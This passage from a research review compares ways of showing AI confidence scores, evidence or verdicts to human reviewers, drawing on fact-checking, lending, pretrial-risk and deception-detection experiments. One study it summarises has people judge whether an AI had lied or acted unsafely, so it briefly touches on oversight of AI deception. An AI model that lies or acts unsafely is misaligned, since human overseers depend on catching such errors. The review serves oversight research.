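V was roughly convex, and a statistical test did not reject convexity. By the reasoning above, people should see the exact score on every statement they judge. But V was fairly flat between 0.33 and 0.69, the range in which people beat GPT-4o, so the predicted benefit of showing the score there was tiny.

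### Five designs compared

Agarwal and colleagues then tested five designs on 2,000 new people. Each person judged eight statements under every design, in random order. In the first two designs, GPT-4o's answer was final for statements where its confidence was high, and the accuracy figures include those statements.

| Statements people judged | What they saw | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
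|---|---|---|---|
| Scores from 0.33 to 0.69 | The exact score | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| Scores from about 0.4 to 0.68 | 57% on every statement | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| All | The exact score | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| All | One of three levels (24%, 57% or 81%) | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| All | 65% on every statement | 67.3% | 68.9% |

Hiding the score made no detectable difference when GPT-4o had already decided the confident cases. The two designs could differ only on statements scored from 0.33 to 0.69, about 45% of the total. The overall gap of 0.2 points therefore amounts to less than half a point on those statements. Showing the model's output also did no harm, unlike in Bondi and colleagues' test with wildlife photographs.

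When the score was hidden, people still saw the share of statements in their queue that were true, 57%. This is similar to the notice stating the fraud rate that the bank could use. Showing nothing in place of the score would probably have worked somewhat worse, because people who did not know the rate might have assumed that the queue had the same mix as the whole collection, which was 65% true. The experiment did not test this, since every group was given such a figure.

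When people judged every case, showing them the score raised their accuracy by about 3.5 points, but they were still about a point less accurate than GPT-4o alone. Showing the score as one of three levels worked as well as showing the exact score.

Most of the predictions were accurate, including the two for designs with automation. The clearest departure from the assumption was in the last row of the table, where people did 1.6 points better than predicted. Agarwal and colleagues think the likely reason is that statements GPT-4o was confident about were also somewhat easier for people, which would make a queue with an average score of 0.65 easier than a single statement that scored 0.65. As a result, the method predicted that people would lose about 6 points by not seeing the score, but in the experiment they lost 3.5. People shown the exact score on every statement also did slightly worse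 than in the first stage, but this compares the same display at two different times, so it doesn't test the assumption.

### Why the answer depends on the easy cases

In the designs without automation, the benefit of the score came from statements with low or high scores. Agarwal and colleagues divided the statements into those scoring below 0.40, from 0.40 to 0.68 and above 0.68. People who saw only the overall rate of 65% correctly judged 61%, 64% and 74% of the statements in these groups. Showing the three levels raised accuracy to 73% in the lowest group and 78% in the highest, but left it at about 64% in the middle.

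All of the benefit therefore came from statements that a system with escalation would never send to a person. Even on these statements, people were right less often than if they had copied GPT-4o's answers. The average score was 0.24 in the lowest group and 0.81 in the highest, so GPT-4o alone was right on 76% and 81% of the statements, respectively.

An experiment that sends people every case can therefore show a clear gain from a visible score, but that gain can vanish once a system handles the confident cases itself. The top half of the table matches a bank's situation, and there showing or hiding the score hardly affects accuracy. A bank that read only the bottom half would conclude that it should show scores to reviewers. It could instead decide on other grounds, such as wanting blind verdicts to monitor the model.

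The result for three levels also has limited relevance to a queue of escalated cases, because the middle level covered almost exactly the statements that GPT-4o would have escalated. If the bank labelled payments as low, medium or high risk and escalated only the medium ones, its reviewers would see "medium risk" on every payment, which is little more than a deferral notice. To distinguish between these payments, the bank would have to divide the borderline band, and a flat V leaves little to gain from doing so.

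### Effort and overconfidence

In the first stage, people spent about 40% less time on a statement that GPT-4o scored as certainly true than on one it scored 0.5. This could undermine the case for showing scores, because a reviewer who stops checking adds nothing to the model's answer. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* cites an experiment with recruiters in which more precise predictions reduced effort by nearly 40% and made decisions worse. A strong enough loss of effort would make V non-convex.

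Among the fact-checkers, the loss was too small to do that. People took 44.6 seconds per statement with the score on screen and 48.3 with only the overall rate. They saved about 7 seconds when the score was above 0.75 and about 4 when it was below 0.25. Between those values they saved about 1 second, which was not statistically significant, though they looked things up slightly less often. Reviewers of escalated cases get only cases with uncertain scores, so a loss of effort is a weaker reason to hide scores from them than from people who judge every case.

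People did worse than GPT-4o on confident statements, and their overconfidence in their own judgment seems to explain this better than distrust of GPT-4o does. Of the statements they called certainly false, 29% were true, and of those they called certainly true, 16% were false. Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much weight people gave each source of information and compared it with the weight it deserved. Correcting the excess weight people gave their own information would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting the weight they gave GPT-4o would raise it by only 0.1.

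An earlier study of professional radiologists, which Agarwal and Moehring also worked on, found the opposite. The radiologists gave a weight of 0.87 to their own reading and 0.26 to the AI, where 1 is the correct weight for each. The fact-checkers gave 1.6 to their own information and 0.8 to GPT-4o. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs may misjudge their own abilities but trust outside advice. If so, telling experienced fraud staff how often they are wrong might not help them much, though it might have helped these fact-checkers.

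A designer could try to correct for stubborn reviewers by exaggerating the scores. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the effect of reporting every score of 0.75 or more as certainty that a statement is true, and every score of 0.32 or less as certainty that it is false. If people responded to the exaggerated scores as they did to unaltered ones, accuracy without automation would reach 74.7%. Once people had learned what the exaggerated scores meant, accuracy would settle at 73.3%, slightly below the 73.5% predicted for unaltered scores, because the exaggerated ones carry less information.

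A formula can also combine the person's stated probability with the model's score. The best formula Agarwal and colleagues found was right 75.3% of the time, compared with 74.9% for the design that let GPT-4o decide the statements it was confident about and showed people its scores on the rest. Collecting reviewers' probabilities would therefore have barely improved accuracy on this task.

In an interview with MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, Moehring suggested that designers instead train models to concentrate on information people are not already using, which would also reduce the risk of people counting the same clue twice. The fact-checkers saw GPT-4o's score but none of its reasons, so the experiment doesn't show whether evidence would have helped them. Google DeepMind's study of people rating AI answers comes closer to addressing that question.

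### The same curve with a 2026 model

GPT-4o was a leading model when the experiment took place in 2024. Because V describes how people respond to scores, Agarwal and colleagues could reuse it with a newer model's scores without recruiting new participants. They used scores that GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 model with web search, gave to 5,000 of the statements.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 73.3% | 86.4% |
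| People judge everything and see the score | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| Model settles confident statements, people see the score on the rest | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of statements that go to people | 45.5% | 13.9% |

With Sol, asking people to judge everything would lower accuracy by more than 3 points. Escalating the uncertain statements would add about 0.4 points before rounding, compared with 2.3 for GPT-4o. On the statements they would judge, people would be about 3 points more accurate than Sol, compared with about 5 for GPT-4o. Most of the statements Sol would escalate lie close to the edges of the band, where people and the model are about equally accurate.

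Even this may overstate what people would add. The calculation assumes that they would do as well on a statement that Sol scores at 0.5 as on one that GPT-4o scored at 0.5. But GPT-4o could not search the web, so many of the statements it scored near 0.5 were probably easy to settle with a search. If Sol has searched the web and still scores a statement near 0.5, a person with a minute and a Google link is less likely to find the answer.

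Sol is also more accurate than the table suggests. Agarwal and colleagues checked 20 of the cases where Sol disagreed with the official answer and found that the official answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12 of them. If that proportion held for all of Sol's disagreements, its true error rate would be about 5%, not 14%.

### When a yes or no works better than the score

Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, found a clear benefit from withholding the exact score. They recruited 149 American loan specialists with an average of 12 years' experience. Each specialist decided whether to approve 50 loan applications, modelled on real ones for which the researchers knew whether the borrower had repaid on time. The specialists saw no AI output for ten applications and the AI's estimated probability of repayment for another ten. For the other thirty, they saw only a yes or no indicating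 whether that probability was above a cut-off. The cut-off was 30% for ten applications, 50% for ten and 70% for ten.

Specialists made the best decisions when they saw a yes or no with the cut-off at 50%, which amounts to the model's recommendation. They were right 74% of the time, compared with 70% when they saw the exact probability and 68% when they saw no score. They also decided about 7% faster than with the exact probability. Cut-offs at 30% and 70% gave no such benefit (specialists were right 69% and 67% of the time), so simplicity alone does not explain the result.

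Dreyfuss and Hoong's explanation is that a coarse message can offset a bias in how people use a precise one. For example, a specialist who gives the AI too little weight might approve a doubtful-looking applicant only if the AI's probability is above 65%. This specialist would reject the applicant if shown a probability of 55%. If told only that the probability is above 50%, the specialist would make the better decision and approve, because the same message also covers applicants at 80% or 90%.

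Following the AI was the better decision because the specialists' own judgments did not help to predict repayment once the model's probability was known. The model had all the application information that the specialists could see, and on its own it would have been right 82% of the time. Dreyfuss and Hoong assume that a person must make the final decision, partly for legal reasons, so the designer's task is to get that person to follow the model more often.

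Agarwal and colleagues show that the two results are compatible. When they recalculated their design to maximize agreement with GPT-4o rather than accuracy, the best display was also a two-way signal, split at about 0.52. Such a signal makes people follow the model more often, which is an improvement only if they have no information that the model lacks. Fact-checkers with a search engine did have more information, and the exact score helped them better judge when to overrule the model.

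The loan result may not carry over to escalated cases, even when reviewers have nothing to add. A yes at 50% was persuasive partly because it covered applicants with very high probabilities. If a lender decided those applications automatically and escalated only the ones between 30% and 70%, a yes would mean an average probability of about 60%, assuming an even spread. A specialist who wants 65% would still refuse.

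The bank can test whether its reviewers' judgments add information to the model's score. Alur, Raghavan and Shah, in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, group cases that a whole class of algorithms can't tell apart, then check whether experts' judgments still predict the outcome within each group. In a chest X-ray task, human judgment could improve on the algorithms for nearly 30% of patients. In a simple version of this test, the bank would take payments that all scored about 0.55, have reviewers judge them without seeing the score, and compare the fraud rate among payments they called fraudulent with the rate among those they cleared. If the first rate is no higher than the second, the reviewers are adding nothing to the score.

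### Showing advice on some cases only

The first reviewer at the bank would get the full 72.5% if the score appeared only on unclear payments, because the reviewer could not then copy it on clear ones, where copying does harm. Two research groups have built rules that try to do this.

McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, describe a rule that can recommend either answer or make no recommendation. The person's own decision stands if there is no recommendation or they ignore it. A recommendation therefore changes the decision only when someone follows it and would otherwise have decided differently. So a designer who knows how people decide alone should train the rule on their mistakes as well as on what predicts the outcome. A bank that did this would withhold recommendations on payments its reviewers usually get right,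 even if the model's confidence were fairly high.

McLaughlin and Spiess tried several rules in a simulated hiring task with 25 decisions per person. The most successful rule was based on the assumption that people follow recommendations only when they are unsure. People who used it made better decisions than both people working alone and the best algorithm alone. This is uncommon. In a 2021 review they cite, 53 articles reported results for people alone, the algorithm alone and assisted people, and assisted people did best in only 16 of them.

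As with Giacchetta and colleagues' policy, people may respond differently once the rule is in use. A recommendation to hire means less if the system recommends hiring everyone, and reviewers may work out that the system shows nothing when it predicts they will be right.

In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, Noti and Chen (2022) tested a rule that used a person's own estimate to decide whether to show them an algorithm's. In their experiment, 1,096 people each assessed 50 defendants, estimating the risk that each defendant would break the terms of their release before trial. One group always saw the algorithm's estimate after giving their own, and could then revise. For another group, the rule, trained on 6,250 earlier human predictions, compared the two estimates and showed the algorithm's only if it was likely to be more accurate. The rule showed the algorithm's estimate 37%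 of the time.

Noti and Chen scored each prediction as 1 minus the squared error, so higher is better. People who received advice selected by the rule averaged 0.781, compared with 0.770 for those who always received advice and 0.719 for those who never did. Those who received it at random times averaged 0.755, so showing advice less often did not by itself raise the score. A hypothetical perfect rule, which used the actual outcomes to decide when the algorithm was closer, reached 0.825.

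People also responded much more strongly to occasional advice. They moved 81% of the way towards the algorithm's estimate when the rule selected the advice and 77% when it came at random, but only 32% when it came every time. Noti and Chen call this a scarcity effect and suspect that people get used to constant advice and stop attending to it. Within the random group, those who happened to receive less advice followed it more closely, which supports this explanation. The effect means that a badly timed recommendation may do more damage in a system that rarely makes one.

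Constant advice also changed people's first estimates, which they made before seeing any advice on the case. Without advice, people predicted zero risk in 10.5% of predictions, and these were more accurate than their predictions on average. The algorithm never predicted zero, and people who always saw its estimates almost stopped predicting it. Those who saw only selected advice still predicted zero 11.0% of the time. If a bank shows every score, its reviewers might likewise gradually stop making judgments that differ usefully from the model's.

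People scored better on average under the rule, but the kind of error they made shifted. Noti and Chen counted any estimate above 30% as a prediction that the defendant would break the terms. By that measure, people with selected advice wrongly flagged 23% of the defendants who kept to the terms, compared with 38% when advice was constant. But they missed 51% of the defendants who broke the terms, compared with 42%. A bank that adopted such a rule to improve accuracy could block fewer honest customers but let more fraud through, and would have to decide whether it wanted that trade-off.

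## Labels, confidence or evidence alone for raters checking AI answers

A system can show reviewers the information a model found while hiding its conclusion, which is a middle option between blind review and a visible score. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this option on cases that an AI had escalated. They showed different parts of a fact-checking AI's output to different groups of people.

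### An AI that checks sentences written by Gemini

The 1,918 sentences in the study came from answers that Google's chatbot Gemini gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers had labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the researchers treated the majority label as the truth.

The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained on examples of people checking facts. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, quoted evidence word for word, explained what the quotes implied for each claim and gave a verdict on the whole sentence. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, threw out badly formatted runs and took the most common verdict. Its confidence was the share of the remaining runs that reached that verdict, and this share matched its accuracy fairly well.

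The AI alone judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly. A first round of 475 crowd workers, using web searches but no AI, reached 80.6% by majority vote on each sentence. The researchers then used the AI's verdict where its confidence was above 0.62 and the crowd's verdict for the other 280 sentences. On those 280, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the crowd 71.3%, so using the crowd's verdicts there raised accuracy on the whole collection to 89.3%. The researchers chose the 0.62 threshold on the same sentences they used to measure accuracy, which probably inflated the result a little, but combining the verdicts also beat the AI alone at a range of other thresholds.

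The 280 sentences closely resemble the hypothetical bank's queue, where reviewers are right 70% of the time and the model 60%.

### Ten displays for the uncertain sentences

For the second round, Jain and colleagues split crowd workers into ten groups, averaging 72 people, and gave each group a different display. Everyone could still do their own research. The groups that saw AI output also saw several warnings that it could be misleading.

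The table gives the average accuracy of individual raters on the 280 sentences. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the unaided group. Every display with evidence also included the search results.

| What people saw | When the AI's verdict was right | When it was wrong | All 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results | No clear change | No clear change | 68.7% |
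| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3%* | 64.0% | 73.3%* |
| Evidence and reasoning, with or without confidence (two groups) | Higher* | No clear change | No clear change |
| Verdict | Higher* | No clear change | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | Higher* | Lower* | No clear change |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86%* | Lower* | 69.8% |
| Everything, including confidence | 84%* | Lower* | No clear change |
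| Two opposing cases, one for each verdict | No clear change | No clear change | 64.9% |

The paper reports the unaided group's performance as 69.3% in one chart caption but 67.3% in the appendix. The appendix figure also fits the separate figures for right and wrong verdicts. The gain from evidence is therefore about 6 points, or 4 if the caption is right.

Evidence was the only display that clearly raised accuracy, but the result is less solid than it looks in the table. If evidence had no effect, a difference that large would occur by chance about 2% of the time, and with nine displays to compare, one such result is not very surprising. Evidence did significantly better than two of the other displays (the verdict with confidence, and the two opposing cases), but not significantly better than the remaining six.

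### Evidence compared with a verdict and reasons

Jain and colleagues count a display as causing over-reliance if people who see it do significantly worse than unaided people on the sentences the AI got wrong. Three displays met this test, all of which combined the AI's verdict with reasoning or confidence. Showing the verdict alone did not, but the difference between it and those three may be small. People who saw only the verdict also did somewhat worse on those sentences, and the drop only just missed statistical significance for at least one of the displays not counted as causing over-reliance.

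The display with evidence, reasoning and verdict helped most when the AI was right. Its overall accuracy of 69.8% implies that when the AI was wrong, people who saw the display were right only about 45% of the time, compared with 61.5% for unaided people. The display removed about half of people's mistakes on sentences the AI got right (14.7 points out of 28.7), but turned about a quarter of their correct answers into mistakes on sentences the AI got wrong (16.5 out of 61.5). In Bondi and colleagues' wildlife experiment, a recommendation alone corrected mistakes and introduced them at about the same rate. The raters who saw evidence and reasoning were better at telling good verdicts from bad ones, perhaps because they could check the reasons, but their losses when the AI was wrong still offset most of their gains when it was right.

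Evidence alone removed fewer mistakes, about 28% of them, but there was no sign that it spoiled correct answers. Which display is better therefore depends on how often the AI is right. If m is the share of correct verdicts, evidence alone gives higher accuracy when

79.3m + 64(1 − m) > 86m + 45(1 − m),

which is true for m below about 74%. A system that escalates only uncertain cases will usually be below that figure. If people rated every sentence, the AI would be right 87.7% of the time and the fuller display would probably look better. As in the fact-checking experiment with GPT-4o, results from ordinary cases may therefore not hold for escalated ones. The calculation assumes that people respond to each display in the same way whatever the mix of cases.

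Search results alone and the two opposing cases seem to have had little effect, and people may have ignored them. The opposing cases contained twice as much text as any other display. The researchers had not trained the AI to argue for both sides, so this was a weak test of debate as a method.

People took longer per sentence with each of the nine displays than they did unaided, and longest with search results alone. This is a bad sign for an organisation that shows AI output mainly to speed up its reviewers, although checking web sources is slower than reading a fraud score.

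### Evidence that leans towards a verdict

Each set of quotes came from a run of the AI that had reached the majority verdict, and the AI had chosen them to support its reasoning, so a reader could often have guessed the verdict from them. Surprisingly, the evidence still did no measurable harm when the verdict was wrong. Jain and colleagues suggest that the quotes may have been sound in those cases and that the AI misinterpreted them. People could also open the full search results and find material that the AI had passed over.

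Either safeguard may be missing elsewhere. If the bank's screen listed only a payment's warning signs, the bank would have to add the customer's ordinary history, or access to the whole record, to come closer to what the raters had.

Evidence can only help people who read it, and most participants in *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) did. In the study, 208 crowd workers each saw eight claims, along with an AI's verdict on each claim, its certainty and two documents it had used. For each claim, they chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research. Some also saw a written explanation of the verdict or of the AI's uncertainty. Almost two thirds opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. In earlier studies that linked to evidence on another website, people followed the links between 10% and 28% of the time.

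Participants said they had used the evidence in 68% of their decisions, compared with 52% for the explanation, 41% for the verdict and 31% for the certainty figure. They accepted the AI's verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% when it was wrong. The written explanations did not detectably change how often they accepted the verdict.

That last result doesn't necessarily contradict the DeepMind study, in which adding reasons to a verdict went with over-reliance. Everyone in the later experiment saw the verdict and the certainty, a combination that had already misled the DeepMind raters, so Warren and colleagues could show only that explanations added no further harm. They also gave everyone access to the evidence, so they couldn't test whether the evidence protected people from bad verdicts. In both studies, people made good use of evidence when it was on the same screen as the task.

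Warren and colleagues also found signs that evidence could mislead. They had left out source names to avoid bias, and some participants tried to judge reliability from the writing instead, treating passages with statistics as more trustworthy. The researchers warn that evidence picked to support one side could be very persuasive, especially when the documents are too long to check.

### How much evidence added to the whole system

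Jain and colleagues ran the evidence display again with 264 people to collect enough ratings for a majority vote on each sentence. When those votes decided the 280 uncertain sentences, accuracy on the whole collection was 91.3%, compared with 89.3% for the unaided crowd and 87.7% for the AI alone. The 2-point gain over the unaided crowd is large, given that the change affects only 15% of the sentences.

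Evidence probably explains only part of the improvement. The unaided votes came from the first round, while the new experiment was open to everyone who had taken part in the earlier ones, so many of its raters may have had more practice. The ten groups of the second round offer a fairer comparison because they worked at about the same time. With one rater per sentence, as a bank would usually have, their 6-point gain on the 280 sentences would add about 0.9 points to the whole system's accuracy. A majority vote could make the gain larger or smaller.

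### When raters have had practice

In a third round, the researchers invited the same pool of workers to rate the full collection under four displays, with an average of 471 people per group. Unaided raters got 74.1% of the 280 uncertain sentences right, up from 67.3% in the second round. This was slightly better than the earlier group did with evidence.

Evidence no longer made a detectable difference. The full display, with reasoning, verdict and confidence, now lowered accuracy to 70.0%, a statistically significant drop. Leaving out the confidence figure gave a result between these, not clearly different from unaided work. For the whole system, majority votes produced the following accuracy:

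| What people saw on the uncertain sentences | Whole-system accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 90.3% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 90.5% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 89.3% |
| Everything, including confidence | 88.9% |

A likely reason is that the AI's quotes mainly help beginners, who may not know what to search for or which passage settles the question. After some practice, raters can find the evidence themselves, and the quotes add little. The AI's verdict is still wrong as often as before, and as raters become more accurate, it can mislead them on more questions they would otherwise have answered correctly.

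However, the researchers did not track individual raters between rounds. Some workers had also done fact-checking for other teams, and the less capable ones may have stopped taking part, so the later raters could be better partly because they were different people. The reason for the improvement matters less for choosing a display, because either way the help that suited weaker raters did not suit stronger ones.

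A test with bonuses supports the same conclusion. Jain and colleagues offered some new groups double pay for getting at least 80% of their ratings right. Among raters given this offer, those without aid scored 68.9% on the 280 sentences and those shown evidence scored 72.4%, a difference that was no longer significant. The bonus also did not eliminate over-reliance among people who saw the evidence, reasoning and verdict.

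Practice with an AI doesn't always make people better at working without it. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) followed people for four weeks as they discussed news items with an AI. They questioned it less over time, and their agreement with it rose from 23.0% to 28.5% by the fourth week. Their ability to spot fake items without help got worse. The paper attributes the decline to people using the AI's conclusions without learning how to reach them. The DeepMind raters had worked both with and without AI help, so their improvement does not show what would happen to staff who never worked without it.

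Professional reviewers might respond differently from crowd workers at any stage. In *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026), misleading AI advice lowered accuracy by 17 points among non-experts on an art task and by 7 points among participants in a professional dermatology task, although both groups started at about 51%. The dermatology participants also made less use of good advice. The tasks were too different for a firm comparison, but the results suggest that a display may both help and harm experts less.

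### Other tasks and newer models

Two 2026 studies, both led by Jain, looked for the same benefits outside fact-checking. Neither tested evidence without an answer.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) used questions on subjects ranging from graduate-level science to detecting deception. For the questions on which the model GPT-5-mini was least confident, crowd workers saw its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. On 122 such questions, the workers' accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 points where the model was right and by 5.3 points where the model was wrong, though the smaller increase was not statistically significant.

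Xu and colleagues call this over-reliance, but it does not meet the DeepMind study's definition, because people did no worse than they had unaided. The bigger difference between the studies is that the DeepMind raters were more accurate than the AI on the escalated cases, while in Xu's study the model was more accurate than unaided people, so following it was usually an improvement. The same was true in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), where people checked whether cases met the requirements for a default judgment, a ruling a court can make when a defendant fails to respond. Unaided reviewers were less accurate than the assistant on every requirement. When they saw its recommendations, they accepted some of its mistakes but caught most of them, and their accuracy improved overall.

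The second study, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), had 416 people judge 3,957 items, many of them about whether an AI had lied or acted unsafely. Some people saw up to three candidate answers with reasons. The researchers shuffled these answers and hid the AI's confidence, hoping people would be less likely to defer to its top answer. Others worked through a question that the AI had split into parts, with its answers already filled in where it was confident.

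| Help from the AI | Overall accuracy | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% | About 36% |
| Candidate answers with reasons | 61.7% | 20.6% |
| Question in parts, partly filled in | 64.5% | 21.8% |

These are majority votes of three people. Overall accuracy hardly changed, but people corrected far fewer of the AI's errors. When the AI's first choice was wrong but the list also included a correct answer, people who picked from the list chose the correct one only 11% of the time on a set of questions about lying and 16% on a set about which reply a person would prefer. Hiding the AI's confidence and ranking did not prevent this while the answers and the arguments for them remained visible.

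The comparison has weaknesses. Shi and colleagues have no record that they assigned people to the displays at random, and on some questions the AI helping people could not search the web, while the AI used for comparison could. But the direction of the result agrees with DeepMind's, where showing people an answer with reasons made them worse at catching errors. Shi and colleagues consider showing evidence without a verdict a promising way to avoid this, and want researchers to test it on questions that an AI answers wrongly with high confidence.

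In the DeepMind system, such answers never reached a reviewer. The AI made about 236 mistakes in the whole collection, about 111 of them among the 280 uncertain sentences. The other 125 or so were in sentences where the AI's verdict stood automatically, so no display could have helped reviewers correct them. Mixing already decided cases into the queue as decoys would bring some of these confident mistakes to a reviewer, and showing evidence without a verdict might help the reviewer notice them.

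## How a stated confidence level moves people's decisions

In Jain and colleagues' tests, raters who saw the AI's confidence always saw its verdict too, and often its reasoning, so the effect of the confidence figure is hard to isolate. Other researchers have varied the confidence level itself, and their results are relevant to how the bank's reviewers would respond to a message such as "Fraud, 55% confident". Reviewers might take the 55% as a warning and rely on the recommendation less than if they had seen no figure. They might lean slightly towards "fraud", but only enough to affect their decision when they are undecided. Or they might overlook the number and respond as if the message said only "Fraud".

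### More trust at high confidence, but no gain in accuracy

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, hoped that a confidence figure would help people trust a model at the right times. They asked 72 crowd workers to guess whether people in 1994 US census data earned more than $50,000 a year, based on eight facts such as age and occupation. After 20 practice rounds, each participant judged 40 cases, spread evenly over the model's confidence range from 50% to 100%. They guessed first, then chose between their own answer and the model's, and learned the right answer after every case.

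Half of the participants also saw the model's confidence, expressed as how many times out of ten it was right about similar people. Those who didn't see this figure relied on the model about equally often at every level of confidence. Those who saw it relied on the model much more when its confidence was above 80%. The figure made little difference between 50% and 80%, though people who saw a confidence below 60% seemed to rely on the model slightly less than those who saw no figure.

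Participants' trust changed as intended, but their accuracy did not improve. Participants alone were right 65% of the time and the model 75%, and the model was more accurate at every level of confidence, including the lowest. When participants kept their own answer because the model's confidence was low, they were therefore usually keeping the worse answer. Seeing high confidence led participants to better answers, but they seldom disagreed with the model on those cases, so there were few mistakes to correct.

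The same warning would help at the hypothetical bank. Reviewers there are more accurate than the model on escalated payments, so a figure that made them stick to their own verdicts more often would raise their accuracy.

Half of the participants in Zhang and colleagues' experiment never saw the model's prediction. They could hand a case to the model without knowing its answer, and the confidence figure influenced them much as it influenced the participants who saw the prediction. The bank's deferral notice could therefore include "55% confident" without saying which way the model leaned. However, the experiment was small, with only nine people in each of its eight versions.

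### Confident mistakes and hesitant right answers

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, studied what happens when an AI's stated confidence doesn't match its correctness. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants answered each puzzle, saw a simulated AI's answer and stated confidence (high, moderate or slight), and could then revise their own answer. The AI was right on ten of the puzzles.

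The researchers called a case calibrated if the AI was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, and miscalibrated if it was right with low confidence or wrong with high confidence. Each participant saw eight calibrated cases, seven miscalibrated ones and five with medium confidence. Seeing the AI's answer raised participants' accuracy by 20 percentage points on the calibrated cases and by 2 points on the miscalibrated ones.

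The table shows how prone people were to two mistakes. In both columns, 1 means people made the mistake as often as they avoided it, and lower is better.

| AI's stated confidence | Giving up a right answer after wrong advice | Staying wrong despite right advice |
|---|---|---|
| High | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| Medium | 0.07 | 1.44 |
| Low | 0.14 | 5.96 |

When the AI's stated confidence was low, people mostly ignored its advice, even when it would have corrected their mistake. When its stated confidence was medium, people very rarely gave up a right answer because of it, and those who had started out wrong took the AI's right answer nearly as often as they refused it. Each confidence level came with different puzzles, in the same order for everyone, so the puzzles may explain part of why medium confidence looks best.

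"Calibrated" here describes single cases, which is unusual. Even a perfectly calibrated model gives some wrong answers with high confidence and some right answers with low confidence. It is wrong on 5 of every 100 recommendations it makes with 95% confidence, and right on 55 of every 100 it makes with 55% confidence. Fregosi and colleagues suggest that participants may have sensed when confidence and correctness didn't match. A simpler explanation is that they followed high-confidence advice and discounted low-confidence advice, which helps on the calibrated cases and fails on the others. Accuracy on the miscalibrated cases didn't fall overall, probably because people would have got few of them right anyway. In a pilot, people working alone solved only about 26% of the puzzles.

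Fregosi and colleagues discuss a 2022 experiment by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou in which making an AI look more confident than it was sometimes improved people's accuracy. Deliberately overstating confidence can work when people make too little use of good advice, but at the bank it would push reviewers towards a model that is less accurate than they are. Agarwal and colleagues' calculation for fact-checkers also suggests that any benefit would disappear once people learned what the exaggerated scores meant.

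### When the AI accuses someone of lying

*Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025) seems at first to show the opposite of what Zhang and colleagues found. Its 373 participants each judged ten accounts of events such as operations and car accidents. Half of the accounts contained lies. Participants saw an AI's verdict on a scale from −50 (a lie) to +50 (the truth), with values near 0 meaning undecided, and then gave their own verdict on a slider with the same scale. The AI was fictitious, and participants were told that it was right either 54% or 89% of the time.

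The more confident the AI was, the further people's answers were from its own, especially when it rated an account as a lie. When the 89% model was very confident that an account was a lie, people's answers were on average 26 points more trusting than the model's. When it was very confident that an account was true, their answers were on average 15 points less trusting. With the 54% model, the gaps were 40 and 23 points.

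Loconte and colleagues interpret this as people rejecting confident judgments. But distance from the AI's verdict is a poor measure of its influence. Someone who ignored the AI and always answered +10 would be 15 points away from a verdict of −5 and 55 points away from a verdict of −45. Adding the average shifts to the middle of each confidence range gives a rough idea of where people's answers ended up:

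| AI's verdict | AI's value | People's answer, 89% model | People's answer, 54% model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie, very confident | −45 | −19 | −6 |
| Lie, undecided | −5 | +3 | +1 |
| Truth, undecided | +5 | +13 | +11 |
| Truth, very confident | +45 | +30 | +22 |

People followed the AI only partway. Their answers at the two extremes fit a weighted average of the AI's value and an opinion of their own that leaned 12 points towards believing the speaker. In that average, the 89% model would get a weight of about 54% and the 54% model about 31%. The lean would also explain why people departed most from the AI when it accused someone of lying, since an accusation is further from what they already believe. Psychologists have long found that people tend to assume others are honest. Loconte and colleagues add that people may be reluctant to accuse someone, and that those who thought they could outperform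 the AI departed further from its verdicts.

Anchoring alone doesn't explain these results. Tversky and Kahneman's wheel of fortune influenced people although it had no credibility, whereas the AI's influence depended on how accurate people believed it was. Anchoring may still explain some of that influence, since a model barely better than a coin toss moved people almost a third of the way. We can't tell how much from this experiment, because nobody judged the accounts without an AI. The participants' slider also started at 0, which may have drawn their answers towards the middle.

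People who saw the better model's verdicts were worse than the model itself at telling true accounts from false ones. Given one true and one false account picked at random, the 89% model would rate the true one as more truthful 90% of the time, while people who saw its verdicts would do so 76% of the time. If they had only toned down every verdict in the same proportion, they would have matched the model's 90%, so they must also have ranked some accounts differently than the model did.

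The middle two rows of the table are closest to the bank's problem, because a value of 5 on this scale corresponds to a confidence of about 55%. Changing the AI's verdict from a slight lean towards "lie" to a slight lean towards "truth" moved people's average answer by about 10 points with either model. The averaging weights predict only 5 points for the better model and 3 for the worse one. Near the middle, people seem to have responded to which side the AI was on, as they would to a label, as well as to how far it leaned. The researchers didn't test this, and each average is based on fewer than about 200 answers. Even when the AI leaned slightly towards "lie", people's average answer stayed on the "truth" side. A bank reviewer who is inclined to trust customers might likewise clear a payment that a model marked as fraud with 55% confidence.

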